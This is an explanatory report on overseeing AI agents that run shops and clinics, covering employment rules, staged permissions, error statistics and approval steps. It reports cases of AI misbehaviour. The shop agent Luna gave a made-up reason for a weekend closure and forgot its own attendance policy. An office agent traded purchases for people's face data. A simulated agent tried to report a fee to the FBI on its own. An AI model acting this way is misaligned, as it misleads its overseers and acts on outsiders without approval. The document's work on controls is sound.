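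Once these rules apply, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Having a barista click "approve" on Mona's instructions wouldn't meet the oversight requirement if the barista had no power to refuse them.

A company that adapts a general-purpose model for hiring can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, such as managing risks and documenting how the system works. Andon Labs would probably be in this position, since it built the system around the model that recruited the baristas. Calling the café an experiment would not necessarily exempt it, because the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a product reaches the market doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

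One of California's two relevant sets of rules is the Civil Rights Council's anti-discrimination regulations, which have applied to automated employment decisions since October 2025. They cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone, so they apply to Luna's recommendations even when a human makes the final choice. They don't require a human to make that choice, but if Luna paid women less because of their sex, Andon Labs couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had set the wages. The regulations also require employers to keep the related records for four years.

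The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, adopted in 2025, depend much more on how much a person contributes. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces a person in making significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. To count as involved, a person must understand the system's output, review it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses covered by the rules must give people notice, provide an explanation on request and, in some cases, let them opt out. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

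By that test, the privacy rules might not cover the dismissal, because Luna recommended it and people reviewed it and carried it out, as *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports. Luna also made job offers after a few minutes on the phone, and the founders say they watched without intervening, so those offers are much closer to automated decisions. However, the rules mainly cover businesses with annual revenue above about $26 million or large amounts of personal data, so a start-up with ten people may be exempt.

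An operator would be wise to follow the stricter requirements anyway. Keeping the notes from every interview takes almost no effort, and a rejected applicant can't challenge a decision if the only record is no longer in the agent's context window.

### Staged permission in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

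Picking a cream from a list is a far narrower job than running a café, whatever kind of model does it. The AI has no suppliers to bargain with and can't agree to sell anyone a Cybertruck. Its error rate is therefore little evidence about Luna or Mona, but a shop could use the same stages.

Even if the physician finds no serious errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the AI would make about 12 serious errors among the next 400 patients, and the physician would discover them only afterwards. If there were no serious errors in all 500 cases, the upper bound would fall to about 0.6%, or six errors per 1,000 patients.

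Reviewing a weekly sample of cases is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose that each week the AI treats 1,000 patients and makes six serious errors, and a physician checks 50 of the cases. Each week's sample has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the errors. It would take ten weeks of sampling for the cumulative chance to reach 95%, and by then the AI would have made about 60 serious errors. Checking a larger share of unusual cases would help, provided someone can say in advance what makes a case unusual.

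The first stage can also miss problems that affect few people. If one patient in 100 has a condition that makes a certain cream unsuitable, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 patients include nobody with that condition. Testing the agent on invented patients with such conditions could check for these problems before the pilot starts.

Prescriptions that the physician corrects in the first stage should also count as errors. Otherwise, the AI will appear more accurate when the physician catches more of its mistakes.

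A café could use the same stages for stock orders. If Mona placed five orders a day, someone would approve each one for the first 20 days, review the day's orders every evening for the next 80 days, and then check 20 orders a week. 500 good orders would be weaker evidence than 500 good prescriptions, because Mona uses the same notes for every order, which makes the orders less independent of one another than patients are.

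The operator should also decide in advance which events will send the agent back a stage. One serious error in the first 100 orders raises the upper bound from about 3% to 4.7%, and bringing it back to 3% would take nearly 160 orders in total, with no further errors. The count should also restart whenever the model changes. Mona's switch from Gemini to GPT-5.5 would have returned it to the first stage, which is inconvenient but fair because nobody had yet observed the new model placing orders.

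### The dispute over approval steps

In its Y Combinator profile, Andon Labs describes safety from humans in the loop as a mirage, while Willison wants people to approve outbound actions that affect others. They may disagree partly because Andon Labs is picturing people reading everything an agent produces, and Willison only the few messages that affect outsiders.

Each person's workload also depends on who does the checking. If each business needed ten minutes of checking a day, a central team responsible for 500 businesses would need about ten full-time employees to do roughly 83 hours of reading a day. If owners checked their own messages instead, each would spend ten minutes a day. Approval becomes impractical at this scale mainly if the owners expect to do nothing, which is roughly what Andon Labs offers with Pion.

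Approval can't catch something the agent fails to propose, which is a better argument against relying on it. Backlund told Latent Space that when someone asked Luna whether Andon Market was open that day, Luna replied that the shop now closed at weekends to give the team a break, even though it had scheduled people to work that weekend. Luna had stopped using its scheduling tools, lost track of the rota in its own notes, and then produced a sensible-sounding reason for the closure. When the employee was repeatedly late, Luna proposed nothing for a person to approve because, as Stan reports, it had forgotten its own attendance policy.

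Omissions need a different control. Software could alert a person at six every evening if nobody had confirmed the next morning's shift, and this alert would work no matter how convincing Luna's explanation was.

Approvers can also miss the purpose of an action if they see too little of it. Latent Space describes Bengt, an agent in Andon Labs' office that traded Amazon purchases for data to train face recognition. An approver who saw only a $30 order would have no reason to stop it. The price mattered less than the data, because the office could return headphones much more easily than a person could get back every copy of a picture of their face. The request for approval should therefore include what the agent would get in return.

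Willison's rule would have easily handled a failure in the first version of Vending-Bench, a simulation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business but had no way to do so. The simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as cybercrime. When nobody replied, its messages became increasingly urgent. The messages never reached the FBI because the simulation had no connection to it, but an agent with a real email account could have sent them. An approver could have stopped the report in a few seconds. The operator would also need to give the agent a way to close the business, because otherwise the approver would have to reject another message the next day.

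That model is old, and newer ones seem less prone to such breakdowns. Still, reading a rare message to the police takes so little effort that an operator would need very good evidence of reliability to justify skipping it. Routine bread orders are different, because approving them frequently could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

### Applying the evidence to four decisions

An operator can compare decisions by asking how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how soon someone would notice, and how much relevant evidence there is. The last column of the table lists a suggested permission for each decision, based on the trials so far.

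| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Reversibility | Detectability | Evidence | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repricing a snack | A few dollars, paid by the shop | Immediate for later sales | Same day, from sales records | Months of office sales, with some prices below cost | Agent acts alone above a minimum price |
| Ordering stock | Up to the cost of the order | Easy before dispatch, harder afterwards | Usually on delivery | Many orders, with repeated mistakes | Agent acts alone below a spending limit |
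| Dismissing a worker | Lost income, borne by the worker | Partial | Poor if the reasons sound plausible | One real recommendation, after prompting | Agent gathers records; a person decides |
| Moving a robot near people | Injury | Often none | Immediate, but possibly too late | Few trials, with several near misses | Agent moves it only within independent safety limits |

Repricing is the easiest permission to grant. Suppose a snack costs the shop $1.50 and the agent lists it at $1 by mistake. If 40 people buy one before the next morning's sales report, the shop loses $20. Software that rejects any price below cost would prevent that loss. The permission should cover only goods already in the fridge, because letting the agent quote prices for things it hasn't bought is much riskier.

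For stock orders, the operator can compare the cost of checking with the loss it would prevent. A check is worth making if:

error rate × loss per bad order × share of errors caught > cost of the check

A two-minute check at $45 an hour costs $1.50. If 5% of orders are bad and the checker catches 80% of them, the check saves money on average when a bad order would lose more than $37.50. Below that limit, the operator could let the agent place orders unchecked. After 100 independent orders without an error, the operator could use the 3% upper bound as the error rate, which would raise the limit to $62.50. After 500, the 0.6% bound would raise it to $312.50.

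The loss from a bad order depends on more than its price. Petersson said that the agent at the Stockholm café bought a large quantity of tomatoes about two weeks before the opening and that they all rotted. Napkins would have kept, so the agent could have a higher spending limit for napkins than for tomatoes. A first order from an unknown supplier should need approval whatever its price.

That formula is the wrong way to decide on a dismissal, because the operator saves the cost of the check while the worker bears the loss. Staged permission doesn't work either, because dismissals are too rare. Andon Market had one in roughly its first four months, and at three a year it would take 33 years to collect 100 cases. Simulated dismissals could supply more, but they would leave out the employee's side of the story unless someone wrote it in.

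The agent could still collect the attendance records and the messages about each late arrival before a person decides, and ordinary software could alert a manager to the third. An operator should also check a sample of the lateness that the agent excuses. At Andon Market, leniency went unexamined for months before the dismissal, and a review limited to harsh decisions would have missed it.

A robot near people needs controls that act faster than an approver can, because someone may step into its path after the approver has approved a command. The evidence is also limited. Even if none of Claude Opus 4.7's three trials with a robot dog involved a collision, the results would be consistent with a collision rate of up to 63%.

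Collecting 100 clean runs near people would expose them to the risk that the runs are supposed to measure. The operator can start with padded dummies instead, placing them in the robot's path at different distances and speeds. Some runs should have the model command the robot to keep going, to check that the sensors still stop the motors.
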